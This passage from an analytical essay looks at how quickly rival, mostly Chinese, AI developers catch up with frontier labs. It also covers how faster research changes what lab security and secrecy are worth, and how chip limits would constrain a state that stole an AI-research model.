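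Independent work can be fast once someone has shown that a result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small group of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. A company that learns only that a competitor has succeeded knows the idea can work and can assign more people to it.

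Chip shortages have the opposite effect. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch points out that even if these companies knew how to reproduce a new American model on the day it came out, the training run might take three months, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy a known method. Chinese models might therefore stay months behind even if American companies had no secrets left.

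A rival can also match a model without learning the secret behind it, perhaps by using a different method or by spending more to make up for a worse one. Some details of how OpenAI trained o1 may still be secret, although many later models are better than o1.

A sudden change in the lag would be more informative than its average length, but its cause could still be unclear. When AISI found that open-weight models had drawn closer to the frontier in hacking, Chinese developers were both distilling American models and improving their own training methods, so either could have contributed.

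### What a lag is worth when research speeds up

A lag of a few months covers more progress when the frontier moves faster. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lag therefore amounts to about 7 points at the newer pace and 3 at the older one. If the pace doubled again, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, a six-month lag would amount to 14 points, the same as a year's lag today.

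Faster research makes secrets obsolete sooner. Suppose a training method would remain the best available for a year at the current pace of research, but only six months at double the pace. Keeping it secret for six months would protect it for half its useful life at the current pace, and for all of it at double the pace. Security that only delays a thief may therefore become more worthwhile as research speeds up.

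The lag might also change. If everybody's research doubles in speed, a rival that is 7 points behind can cover that distance in three months instead of six. If only the leader's research doubles in speed, the gap grows to 21 points after a year, because the leader gains 28 points and the rival 14. Those 21 points are nine months of progress at the leader's new pace. A leader could pull ahead like this if it had much better AI researchers or could run many more of them.

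A rival could remove part of that advantage by stealing a model that does AI research. The rival would catch up to that model immediately and could then use it to speed up its own work. On this view, past lags are a poor guide to future ones, because no earlier stolen technology could help a rival as much in inventing its successor.

The main reply is that the thief still needs computing power to run the stolen model and to test the ideas it produces. Amodei told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model would not be very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one would be "substantially more difficult" because its makers had optimised it for their own equipment.

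The size of this obstacle depends on how much research slows with fewer chips. Suppose the leader can use the model to build its successor in four months, and the thief has a tenth as many chips. If research speed is proportional to the number of chips, the thief needs 40 months. If it rises only with the square root of that number, the thief needs about 13 months. In both cases the leader finishes first and regains its lead, but the thief may still finish much sooner than it would have without the stolen model.

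Limits on computing power can also loosen. A government could combine several companies' chips for one project, and might use the stolen model to find ways to do the same research with fewer. Even a thief that remained behind could pressure the leader to hurry. Amodei thought the largest lead the United States could realistically hold over China was about two years, and hoped companies could spend six months of it making their models safer. Most researchers now measure leads of roughly four to eight months, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of the advantage.
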